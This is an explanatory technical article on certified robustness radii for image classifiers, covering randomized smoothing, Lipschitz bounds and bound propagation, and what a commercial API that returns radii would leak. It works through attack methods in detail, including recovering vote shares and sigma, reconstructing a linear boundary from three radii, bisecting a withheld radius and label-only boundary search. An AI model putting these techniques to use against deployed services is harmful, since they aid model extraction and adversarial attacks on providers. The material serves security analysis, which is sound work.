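# What certified robustness radii reveal when a machine learning API returns them

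## What is a certified radius, and what would an API return?

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns inputs to classes, such as labeling a photograph "cat". Companies sell access to classifiers through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send an input, called a query, and receive an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. The answer normally includes a class and perhaps a score. It could also include a certified radius, which is a distance from the customer's input. Any input closer than that distance is mathematically guaranteed to get the same class.

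Researchers developed these guarantees in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's prediction. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts that most early defences held up only until somebody designed a better attack. Certification tries to end that cycle by ruling out every attack within some distance of the input, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

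"Distance" here usually means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between two images. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

The robust radius of an input is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. Computing it exactly for a large neural network is infeasible in practice, so sound certification methods compute a lower bound on it, called the certified radius. For example, if the nearest input with a different prediction is at distance 0.5, a method might certify a radius of 0.3. The certified radius does not reveal in which direction that nearest input lies.

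### Three ways to compute a radius

Randomized smoothing is the easiest method to add to an existing model. The provider makes many copies of the input and adds random Gaussian noise to each. The standard deviation of that noise is called the noise level, sigma (σ). The existing model, called the base classifier, labels every noisy copy, and the system returns the class with the most votes. The guarantee applies to this whole voting procedure, not to the base classifier alone.

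What determines the radius is the top-class probability, p: the chance that the base classifier gives the winning class on a random noisy copy. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the provider estimates it from the votes and then takes a lower confidence bound, a slightly smaller number that exceeds the true p only with some small failure probability. The radius is then

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound on p),

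where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes roughly 1). If the lower bound is not above one half, the system abstains, meaning that it declines to certify a class.

When the input moves by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross into another class. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers with the same p, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the winning class's share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. They also proved that the vote probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius. A real network need not have the worst possible boundary, so its robust radius can be much larger.

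A longer form of the formula also uses the probability of the runner-up class:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

with p₁ for the winner and p₂ for the runner-up. When there are only two classes, p₂ equals 1 − p₁, and the expression collapses to σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), the short form. The standard procedure uses the short form even with a thousand classes, by pessimistically treating all the remaining votes as if they belonged to a single rival. That can be wasteful. With σ = 0.5, a winner at 0.6 and a runner-up at 0.1, the long form gives about 0.38 and the short form about 0.13, leaving sampling error aside.

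Suppose a provider uses the short form with σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001, and its model classifies 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph as "cat". The raw share is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.00095, and the one-sided lower bound is roughly 3.09 standard errors below that, at 0.897. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so R is about 0.63. If the model had classified all 100,000 copies as "cat", the lower bound would have been about 0.99993 and the radius about 1.9, the maximum for these settings. With fewer than roughly 50,500 votes for "cat", the provider would have abstained.

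Labelling one noisy copy takes one forward pass, which is a single evaluation of the base classifier. The customer in this example made one query, and the provider ran 100,000 forward passes to answer it. With that many samples, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one image from ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes).

Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer, without sampling. The provider picks a distance, and every pixel enters the network as a range of possible values. Each layer turns the ranges it receives into new ranges wide enough to contain any possible output. The provider then compares the lowest possible score of the predicted class with the highest possible score of each rival. If "cat" must score between 2.1 and 3.4 and "dog" between 0.8 and 1.9, "cat" wins for every image within the chosen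 distance, and the certificate holds. At a larger distance the ranges might overlap, and the certificate would fail, even though the lowest "cat" score and the highest "dog" score may never occur on the same image. Each run either certifies the chosen distance or fails to, so the provider has to run the method at several distances to find a radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this kind of verification takes a lot of time and memory and restricts which networks a provider can use. Tool builders hold a regular contest for it, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

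Lipschitz bounds are simpler. If the gap between two classes' scores can shrink by at most L for each unit of distance the input moves, then the input must move at least m/L to close a gap of m. If the top class leads the runner-up by 1.2 and L = 2, the radius is 0.6. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that the certificate takes one forward pass, provided that the model has a known L and that L is small enough to make the radius useful. The second condition is harder to meet. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, listed only smoothing as scaling to ImageNet-sized models. Since then, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet.

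Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates are deterministic, while a smoothing certificate has a small probability of being wrong. All three assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the computed radius, with success rates of up to 15% against a neural network for handwritten digits. These errors ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the model and the data. Subtracting a fixed margin from the radius does not solve the problem, since attacks could still succeed after a reduction of 0.1. The paper proposes a fix that uses interval arithmetic, but until implementers adopt it or a similar one, the guarantee remains subject to rounding error.

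### What the API could send back

A provider who has computed a radius does not have to return it. The table lists the main options for the cat photograph from the worked case, with invented figures for the rival classes.

| Kind of response | What the customer would get |
|---|---|
| Label only | "cat" |
| Label with abstention | "cat", or "no answer" when the vote is too close |
| Yes or no at a fixed radius | "cat, certified at 0.5: yes" (at 1.0: no) |
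| Class frequencies | "cat 0.90, fox 0.06, dog 0.04" |
| Full radius (a certified response) | "cat, radius 0.63" |

An API can offer abstention with little computation, because predicting the top class takes far fewer samples than certifying a radius for it. Cohen and colleagues needed only 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction, but abstained on 12% of images; with 10,000 copies, abstentions fell to 1%. Anyone who knows sigma can calculate the radius by putting the class frequencies into the formula, so a provider who publishes the frequencies but withholds the radius hides very little. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this reconstruction trivial in *Et Tu Certifications*.

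Confidence scores and counterfactuals are easy to confuse with a certified radius. A confidence score is the model's own measure of how strongly it favours a class on the exact input it received, and it carries no guarantee about nearby inputs. A counterfactual is a nearby input, offered as an explanation, that would have received a different prediction. Its distance from the original input is an upper bound on the robust radius, and it also gives a direction in which the class changes, which a radius does not.

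The customer has no access to the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that are set during training. The customer can choose any input, send as many as money and rate limits allow, and compare the answers for two images that differ in a single pixel. The customer cannot see the training data or the individual votes, or directly compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would hurt the winning class most. But as Cullen and colleagues note, a determined attacker can estimate gradients from sampled answers, or train a substitute model and attack that.

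A caller can produce certificates without the provider's help. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) treated the Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai vision services as base classifiers. They made 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, ran a denoiser over the copies, sent them to each service, and computed radii from the returned labels. Those radii hold for the denoiser, service and vote together, not for the service alone. They are also small, since at σ = 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of at most about 0.375.

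Attackers want different things from this access. Some want to change a prediction by finding an adversarial example. Others want to copy the model using its answers to queries, which is called model extraction. One measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy agrees with the original. Others want data, for example through membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. A number that helps with one of these aims may be useless for another.

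### Why return a radius at all?

Providers have a fairly obvious reason to return a radius. Salman and colleagues imagine a company that wants to sell a "robust" version of its image service, and a radius lets the buyer see how robust each answer is. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the certified neighbourhood as an "operational safety margin" for settings such as driving and medical imaging. A hospital could send every scan with a small radius to a second reader. Customers may well expect the radius too, because Cullen and colleagues think people are likely to see a certificate as a measure of the model's confidence, to be released alongside the class.

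The computation required used to be a good reason not to return certified radii, but it is becoming a weaker one. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image, then subtract a safety offset that they calibrate once on held-out data. One forward pass replaces up to 10,000, and certified accuracy (the share of test inputs with a correct answer certified at a given radius) stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling on their image benchmarks. However, their proof covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, and an attacker's inputs need not come from that distribution.

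Neither Salman and colleagues nor Cullen and colleagues, in their 2025 position paper, name a commercial API that returns certified radii. The four services that Salman and colleagues tested returned labels with confidence scores, and Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as being at "low levels of technology readiness". A provider could have deployed certification privately without publishing it, but for now the certified response is best treated as a design that providers might adopt.

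### A wrong answer can have a large radius

A radius guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues, who would restrict certificates to people with trusted access, illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, again leaving sampling error aside, every image would get a radius of about 0.34.

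Adversarial examples can receive certificates in the same way. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack with full access to the model that makes large changes to an image but keeps them smooth and nearly free of colour shifts, so the image still looks natural. The changes move the image well inside the region that the model assigns to a wrong class. In one case the system labelled an altered photograph of a black swan as a hook and attached a large radius. The certificate was technically correct, because the classifier also labelled everything near the altered image a hook.

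On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the altered images had larger average radii than the untouched ones at all four noise levels tested (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5). On ImageNet the result was mostly the reverse (0.38 against 0.61 at the same noise level), although the attack there tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes to save computation. A customer who rejected inputs with small radii to screen out tampered ones would do badly on CIFAR-10 and somewhat better on ImageNet, and there is no theory for predicting which result a new dataset would give.

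## What does a single radius reveal about the model?

Under randomized smoothing, a certified radius is a confidence score in other units. The provider calculates R = σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound on p), and a caller who knows sigma can run the formula backwards:

lower bound on p = Φ(R/σ),

where Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. For the cat photograph with R = 0.63 and σ = 0.5, R/σ is 1.26 and Φ(1.26) is about 0.896. The caller now knows that the base classifier labelled roughly nine in ten noisy copies "cat".

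An unrounded radius also reveals the exact vote count. In the standard procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the provider runs the model on a small batch of noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on a fresh batch of 100,000 to count the votes for that class. The Clopper-Pearson bound turns the count into the lower bound on p, and a higher count always gives a higher bound. Each count therefore has its own radius, and a caller who knows sigma, the batch size and the failure probability can work out the count from the radius. Near R = 0.63, one vote changes the radius by about 0.00003, so five decimal places are enough to identify the count, while two leave about 360 possible counts.

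A batch of 100,000 copies has 100,001 possible counts, but the provider abstains on roughly the lower half of them, so the radius can carry at most about 15.6 bits of information. Much of that is random noise unrelated to the model. If the provider ran the same photograph again with fresh noise, the count would typically change by about 95 votes, so its last two digits mean very little. By a standard information-theory estimate, 100,000 votes can convey only about 7 bits about a p above one half, enough to distinguish around 120 values of p.

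A caller who receives the class frequencies can compute R, but one who receives only R cannot recover all the frequencies. The answer "cat 0.90, fox 0.06, dog 0.04" identifies the rival classes, which a radius of 0.63 does not. If the provider uses the longer formula, which includes the runner-up's probability, the caller cannot separate the two probabilities that determine the radius. At σ = 0.5, a winner at 0.6 with a runner-up at 0.1 gives a radius of 0.38, and so does a winner at 0.78 with a runner-up at 0.22. If the caller does not know which formula is in use, the short one is the better guess. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that most published work relies on it.

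### Keeping sigma secret

Without sigma, the caller cannot convert a radius into a probability, but can still rank inputs by vote share, because a larger radius always means a larger share. The ratio of two radii also equals the ratio of their Φ⁻¹(p) values. If one photograph has a radius of 0.6 and another has 0.3, Φ⁻¹(p) is twice as large for the first, whatever sigma is.

Sigma is also hard to hide. With 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, a unanimous vote gives the largest possible radius, about 3.81σ. A caller who notices that no radius exceeds 1.91 can divide by 3.81 to get a sigma of about 0.5. Researchers also tend to reuse the same few values. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues trained models at 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the same values Cohen and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10.

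With four candidates for sigma, one unrounded radius may be enough to identify the right one. The caller divides the radius by each candidate and checks whether the result is one of the roughly 49,500 values that a vote count can produce. A wrong candidate would pass only by coincidence. This method is based on arithmetic and has not been tested as an attack, and it assumes that the caller knows the batch size and the failure probability. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al.) reports that its attack still benefited from certificates when it used only an approximate sigma, which is some experimental evidence that approximate knowledge is good enough.

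### A ball with no class change inside

The radius defines a ball around the input within which the class stays the same. One ball shows only that the boundary lies outside it, but two balls with different classes can narrow down the location much more. Suppose one photograph gets "cat" with a radius of 0.63, another gets "dog" with a radius of 0.40, and the two are 1.2 apart. The class must change somewhere on the straight line between them. It cannot change within 0.63 of the first photograph or 0.40 of the second, so every change on that line falls in the remaining stretch of 0.17.

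The caller can also infer something about points outside the ball, because smoothing prevents vote shares from changing abruptly. Salman and colleagues proved that, for any base classifier and any one class, σ · Φ⁻¹(p) changes by no more than the distance the input moves.

Their proof bounds how fast p can change as the input moves. The change is fast when the copies labelled "cat" lie mostly on one side of the input. For a given p, it is fastest when a flat boundary separates them from the other copies, the same worst case that sets the certified radius. The rate is then the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. Converting p into Φ⁻¹(p) divides the rate by that height, so Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, and σΦ⁻¹(p) at a rate of at most one.

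The certificate follows from this because the winner can fall and a rival can rise by at most one unit each per unit of distance the input moves. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most two units per unit of distance, so the input must move at least half the gap before the class can flip, which gives the longer radius formula. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) independently proves the one-unit property, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends it to feature encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers instead of a class.

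A caller can use the property in both directions. At distance d from the cat photograph, the "cat" share must lie between Φ((0.63 − d)/0.5) and Φ((0.63 + d)/0.5), leaving sampling error aside:

| Distance from the photograph | Lowest possible "cat" share | Highest possible "cat" share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.998 |

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the lower limit in this way. At a distance of 0.8, the certificate no longer applies and the class may have changed, but the caller still knows that the model would label at least 37% of the noisy copies "cat".

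A caller can use the same property to recognize the most informative move. If the input moves by 0.1 and the radius falls by the full 0.1, the move points straight at a flat boundary.

### Recovering a linear classifier from three radii

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, and a handful of radii are enough to determine all of it. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total, w·x + b. Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and that the certified radius, computed from the exact p, equals the true distance to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This formula doesn't contain sigma, so keeping sigma secret would not protect the boundary.

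Take w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. The provider knows these numbers and the caller does not. The caller submits three inputs, which all get the same class:

| Input | w·x + b | Radius returned |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 12 + 16 − 5 = 23 | 4.6 |
| (3, 5) | 9 + 20 − 5 = 24 | 4.8 |

On this side of the boundary, the radius has the form n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + c, where (n₁, n₂) is the unit normal, an arrow of length one at right angles to the boundary, and c is an offset. Increasing only the first value by 1, from (3, 4) to (4, 4), raises the radius by 0.6, so n₁ = 0.6. Increasing only the second value by 1, from (3, 4) to (3, 5), raises the radius by 0.8, so n₂ = 0.8. The radius at (3, 4) is 4, so 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + c = 4, which gives c = −1.

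The boundary is therefore the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1, which is the provider's line, 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, divided by five. Moving 4 units from (3, 4) against the normal gives the nearest boundary point, (3 − 2.4, 4 − 3.2) = (0.6, 0.8). The caller can now predict the class of every input. Only the scale of the weights remains unknown, because w = (6, 8) with b = −10 would produce the same classes and radii.

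With d input values, the normal has d components and the offset adds one more unknown, so d + 1 radii suffice. The inputs must share a class and must not all lie in one hyperplane (a line in two dimensions). Because the normal has length one, even d radii almost determine the boundary. The first two radii above leave only (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) as candidates for the normal. A caller who receives only labels would need repeated queries to find each distance, while a counterfactual at the nearest boundary point would give both the distance and the direction.

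### Why a neural network gives away less

The example used exact radii, which a provider who samples cannot return. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 noisy copies, the radius is capped at 1.9. All three inputs lie further than that from the boundary, so the provider would return 1.9 for each, and the caller would learn nothing about the boundary's normal. With that many copies, σ would have to be above about 1.26 for the cap to exceed a radius of 4.8.

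Extra computation hardly raises the cap. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million, even when every copy gets the same class. The cap also affects results for ordinary photographs. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests at σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier was right on 57% of images, and right with a certified radius of at least 1.5 on 29%. So about half of the correct answers had radii between 1.5 and 1.9. Differences between those radii are weak evidence of how far away the boundaries are.

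Sampling error is a second obstacle. Near R = 0.63, it is about 0.003 for each radius and about 0.004 for the difference between two radii. Errors of this size would be harmless with two input values, but an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528, so a typical component of the unit normal is only about 0.0026. Moving one value across its whole range, from 0 to 1, would usually change the radius by less than the sampling error. Computing all 150,529 radii would also take about 192 days on one graphics card, at Cohen and colleagues' 110 seconds each. Changing many values at once would overcome the sampling error far more efficiently, at least for a linear classifier.

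The equations fail for a neural network, though, because its boundary bends. The radius is the distance to a worst-case flat boundary, and the real network may have no boundary there. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a single number. With σ = 1, the base classifier answers "B" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "A" everywhere else. At zero, 54% of noisy copies get "A", which certifies a radius of 0.1. At every other input the share of "A" is higher, so the smoothed classifier always answers "A" and its robust radius is infinite.

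Even in that case, the caller would have been right to read the vote share as 54%. The caller can recover the score from the radius even when the certificate is too loose to show the distance to the boundary.

### Exact, Lipschitz and smoothing certificates

How much a caller can read from a radius depends on how the provider computed it.

| Certificate | What the caller can work out from one radius | What limits it |
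|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true distance to the nearest class change | Rounding errors |
| Lipschitz | The gap between the top two scores, R × L | A secret L; rounding errors |
| Smoothing | The vote share, Φ(R/σ) | Sampling error, the cap, a secret sigma |

An exact certificate reveals the most about the boundary. Jin and colleagues define it as a radius that is both sound (no input within it gets another class) and complete (some input within any larger distance does). A sphere of that radius around the input therefore touches the boundary. Few providers could offer an exact certificate, since Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled past networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes).

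A caller who knows the Lipschitz constant L can multiply a Lipschitz radius by L to recover the score gap. The provider computes the radius without sampling, so the recovered gap has no random error and no cap.

It may leak a gradient too. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their scores follow a single linear formula within each small region of inputs. Jin and colleagues use this fact to find attack directions when they have full access to the model. A caller without that access could submit d + 1 inputs from one region and solve for the slope of the gap up to the unknown factor L, as in the linear example. This follows from the mathematics, but it requires inputs close enough together to share a region and a runner-up, and radii with enough decimal places to show their tiny differences.

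How well a Lipschitz radius locates the boundary depends on L. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compared the simplest bound on L, the product of the bounds for each layer, with an estimate of how steep the network is near an input. For a standard 110-layer network trained with noise at σ = 0.25, the estimate was 25 and the product was about 3 trillion. With that product as L, a gap of 1 would certify a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is useless to a customer. For LiResNet, a network designed to keep L small, the estimate was 7.9 and the product was 9. The estimates came from a search that can miss the steepest point, but that error is far too small to explain the difference between the networks. The network with the useful certificates is also the one whose radii reveal the most about where the boundary could be, which is a disadvantage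 for the provider.

A radius from bound propagation depends on the ranges of values at every layer, so there is no comparably simple formula for converting it into the score. The caller still learns that the prediction does not change within that distance of the input.

### Newer formulas change the conversion

All the smoothing conversions above assume that the caller knows which formula the provider used, and researchers keep proposing new ones. Delattre and colleagues improve the longer formula by pooling the unlikely classes, which typically leaves three to five groups in total on ImageNet. The radius then depends on the number of groups and the counts for several of them, so it no longer identifies a single vote count.

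The longer formula can also certify a class that has less than half the votes. At σ = 0.5, a winner with a vote share of 0.4 and a runner-up with 0.1 gets a radius of about 0.26. A caller who assumed the short formula would infer from that radius that the winner's vote share was 0.70.

Delattre and colleagues also propose a radius that accounts for the base classifier's smoothness. The standard formula assumes the worst case that Salman and colleagues allow for, in which Φ⁻¹(p) changes by 1/σ per unit of distance. If the base classifier is known to be smoother, Φ⁻¹(p) changes more slowly and the same vote share gives a larger radius. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) derived a related bound earlier.

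A smoothness-adjusted radius depends on both the vote share and the local smoothness, so a caller who has only the radius cannot recover either one. If the provider also returned the class frequencies, the caller could solve for the smoothness, which the standard radius does not reveal. Delattre and colleagues present their smoothness-adjusted results as approximations because they could only estimate the local smoothness constant. To guarantee such a radius, a provider would need a proven bound on that constant.

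## How many queries does it take to recover a withheld radius?

A caller may be able to work out a radius that the provider withholds from the rest of the API's answers, and the number of queries needed depends on what those answers contain. One query is enough if the API returns class frequencies, but the caller needs thousands if it returns single votes. If it returns only the majority label, some radii cannot be recovered with any number of queries.

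This section counts queries and forward passes separately because the caller pays for queries and the provider pays for forward passes. A certified response uses one query and 100,000 forward passes. The comparison of alternatives uses the cat photograph again, with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9. That share corresponds to a radius of 0.64, which the provider's confidence bound lowers to 0.63. The comparison assumes that the caller knows σ and wants the radius to within about 0.01. The counts are calculated, except where a source reports a measurement.

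### Counting votes one at a time

Some APIs return the base classifier's label for any image the caller sends. A company might sell this as its ordinary product, alongside a "robust" version with smoothing. The caller can then run the certification procedure themselves by sending each of n noisy copies of an image as a separate query, as Salman and colleagues did with four commercial vision services.

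The accuracy of the result depends on n. The measured share has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(p(1−p)/n), which is 0.03 for p = 0.9 and 100 copies. To turn an error in p into an error in R, multiply it by the slope of the radius formula. The slope of Φ is the normal density φ, the height of the bell curve, so the slope of the inverse function Φ⁻¹ is 1/φ. The standard error of the radius is therefore

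σ · √(p(1−p)/n) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

At p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the normal density at that point is 0.1755. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives an error of 0.855/√n. The error is about 0.085 after a hundred queries, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 7,300.

Larger radii cost more, because they depend on a handful of dissenting votes:

| Vote share | Radius at σ = 0.5 | Queries for a standard error of 0.01 |
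|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 7,300 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 35,000 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 220,000 |

The counts also grow with the square of sigma, so the same precision takes a quarter as many queries at σ = 0.25 as at σ = 0.5. An attacker looking for fragile inputs needs only the lower query counts in the table.

An attacker also needs far fewer queries because they don't need a guarantee. If 90 of 100 noisy copies come back as "cat", the best estimate of the radius is 0.64, give or take 0.085. With the same 100 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, a caller could certify a radius of only about 0.38.

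Even a caller who does want certificates can use fewer copies by stopping early on easy images. Park and colleagues tested two such stopping rules on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10,000 copies. At their looser settings, the rules averaged about 2,400 and 2,800 copies per image, and certified accuracy stayed at about 71%. However, that comparison allowed a failure probability of 0.25, which is very lenient compared with the usual 0.001.

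Adding the noise locally also lets the caller estimate the direction of the boundary, which no single radius gives. The caller knows which noise went with which label, and the copies that lost the "cat" label tend to lie on the boundary's side, so averaging their noise gives a rough direction towards it. For a flat boundary, 7,300 labels would give a direction with a cosine of about 0.67 to the true one on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.13 on an ImageNet photograph, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

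The caller loses that information if the provider adds the noise and returns one vote per call. The caller can still send the same photograph 7,300 times and count the votes. These repeated calls are easy to spot, and a provider could defeat them by always using the same noise for the same image. A caller could respond by changing the photograph imperceptibly between calls. A change of 0.001 in the input moves the radius computed from the exact vote share by at most 0.001, so the votes would still give a good estimate of the radius.

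*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a system that would answer in nearly this form. ProxC-A, the version that needs the least computation, adds fresh noise once, labels the noisy copy, and returns the label if the class score is above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. Suppose that repeated calls return "cat" 85% of the time, another class 5% of the time and no answer 10% of the time. The abstentions could have been "cat" or not, so the vote share for "cat" is between 0.85 and 0.95, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is between 0.52 and 0.82. More queries would not remove the uncertainty caused by the abstentions.

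### Answers that already contain the radius

If the API returns class frequencies, the caller can compute the radius from one query by applying the formula. Rounding makes the result slightly uncertain. "Cat 0.90" could mean anything from 0.895 to 0.905, which puts the radius between 0.63 and 0.66 before the confidence bound. The uncertainty is larger near the top of the range, where a reported 0.99 covers radii from about 1.09 to 1.29.

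The number of queries also depends on how many copies the provider runs for each one. A provider who only wants to name a class may run just 100. The frequencies then have an error of 0.085, the same as for 100 separate votes, because grouping the votes into one answer doesn't change the statistics. The caller would have to average about 73 such answers to reduce the error to 0.01, which takes 7,300 forward passes in total.

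An API might instead let the caller ask, "Is this prediction certified at radius r?" and accept any r. This looks more discreet than returning a number, but bisection recovers the number almost at once. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, no radius exceeds about 1.9, so the caller starts in the middle of that range and halves it with every answer. For the cat photograph, whose radius is 0.632 to three decimals, the exchange would go like this:

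| Query | Radius asked about | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | no | 0 to 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.475 | yes | 0.475 to 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.713 | no | 0.475 to 0.713 |
| 4 | 0.594 | yes | 0.594 to 0.713 |
| 5 | 0.653 | no | 0.594 to 0.653 |
| 6 | 0.623 | yes | 0.623 to 0.653 |
| 7 | 0.638 | no | 0.623 to 0.638 |
| 8 | 0.631 | yes | 0.631 to 0.638 |

Eight queries are enough to recover a withheld radius. If the provider stores the vote count after the first query, answering all eight takes 100,000 forward passes, and eight more queries would identify the exact count, since there are only about 49,500 possible counts above the abstention threshold. If the provider draws fresh noise for every query, answering all eight takes 800,000 forward passes, and the radius varies by about 0.003 between answers, so there is little point in continuing after the eighth.

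Deterministic certificates, such as those from bound propagation or a Lipschitz bound, don't vary randomly between queries, so the caller can keep bisecting for as long as the API accepts more decimal places. Each additional digit takes a little over three queries. A service that lets callers choose the threshold therefore effectively reveals the radius.

### When only the majority label comes back

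Now suppose that the provider counts the votes from 100 noisy copies of the photograph and returns the winning label but not the count. If "cat" has a vote share of 0.9, it practically always wins, so the caller learns nothing by sending the photograph again.

A caller cannot in general compute a withheld radius from labels, however many it collects, because two models with identical labels can have different radii. In the one-number example from Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier returns "A" for every input, but the certified radius at zero is only 0.1. Replacing the base classifier with one that always returns "A" leaves every majority label unchanged but makes the radius at zero unlimited.

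Abstentions reveal some information about the radius. With 100 copies, two classes in contention and a failure probability of 0.001, the standard prediction rule names a class only if it gets at least 67 votes. When the top class's true share of the votes is near two thirds, the API will answer on some calls and abstain on others, and the caller can estimate the share from how often it abstains. This works for shares between roughly 0.55 and 0.78, or radii between about 0.06 and 0.39 at σ = 0.5, because outside that range the response hardly ever varies.

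What the caller can always do is look for the boundary. Attackers call this a decision-based search, because it uses only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump, a well-known attack of this type, starts from any image that the API does not label "cat", say a photograph of a dog, and bisects along the straight line between the two. If they are 100 apart, 14 queries find a point where the label changes to within 0.01. That point is usually a long way from the cat photograph, so the attack then repeats a loop:

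1. Make many small random changes to the boundary point and query each one. The changes that produce "cat" and those that don't show roughly which way the boundary faces.
2. Step away from the boundary in that direction, into the region of the other class.
3. Bisect back towards the cat photograph, which gives a new boundary point that is usually closer to it.

Most of the queries go into the first step. On a flat boundary, 1,000 random changes give a direction whose cosine with the correct one is about 0.41 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 0.06 for an ImageNet photograph (150,528 values). With 10,000 changes, the cosines are 0.82 and 0.20. Ten rounds of 1,000 changes would take slightly more than 10,000 queries, and the provider would run about a million forward passes to answer them. Abstentions also make the boundary harder to locate. At σ = 0.5, an API that takes a vote over 100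 noisy copies of the input would often abstain within about 0.2 of a flat boundary, on either side.

The search yields an upper bound on the robust radius, which can be far above the certified radius that the provider withheld. Cullen and colleagues used gradients to attack smoothed models, and their best method also used the certificates. At σ = 0.5, its successful attacks typically produced adversarial examples 56% beyond the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 127% beyond it on ImageNet. If a caller finds an adversarial example at distance 1.0, those ratios would put the certified radius at 0.64 for CIFAR-10 or 0.44 for ImageNet. A search that uses only labels has less information, so its gap would probably be wider.

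The caller can also add noise to the input locally, query the API with each noisy copy, and count the returned majority labels as votes. This takes the same 7,300 queries at p = 0.9, but the provider now runs 100 forward passes for each query, or 730,000 in total. The resulting radius is for a classifier that has been smoothed twice. If the boundary is flat, this radius matches the provider's, because smoothing doesn't move a flat boundary. The method fails in the one-number example because every vote would be "A".

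Of the API responses compared, only the bare label withholds substantial information about the radius. Label-only access is still useful for other purposes, including some membership inference attacks.

### Training a predictor instead

A caller who wants thousands of radii might prefer to train a network to predict them. RRISE, the fast predictor that Park and colleagues built for providers, gives some idea of what a caller could achieve.

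The predictor learns to reproduce the base classifier's vote shares over up to 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. It starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training changes only its last layer.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the first step takes 500 million forward passes, or 10,000 copies per image. Using 500 copies instead made almost no difference to the reported accuracy, so an outsider with access to base-classifier labels might need only 25 million queries. Direct counting, at 7,300 queries per radius, would reach that total after about 3,400 radii. Beyond that, the predictor takes fewer queries overall, because the caller no longer needs to contact the API.

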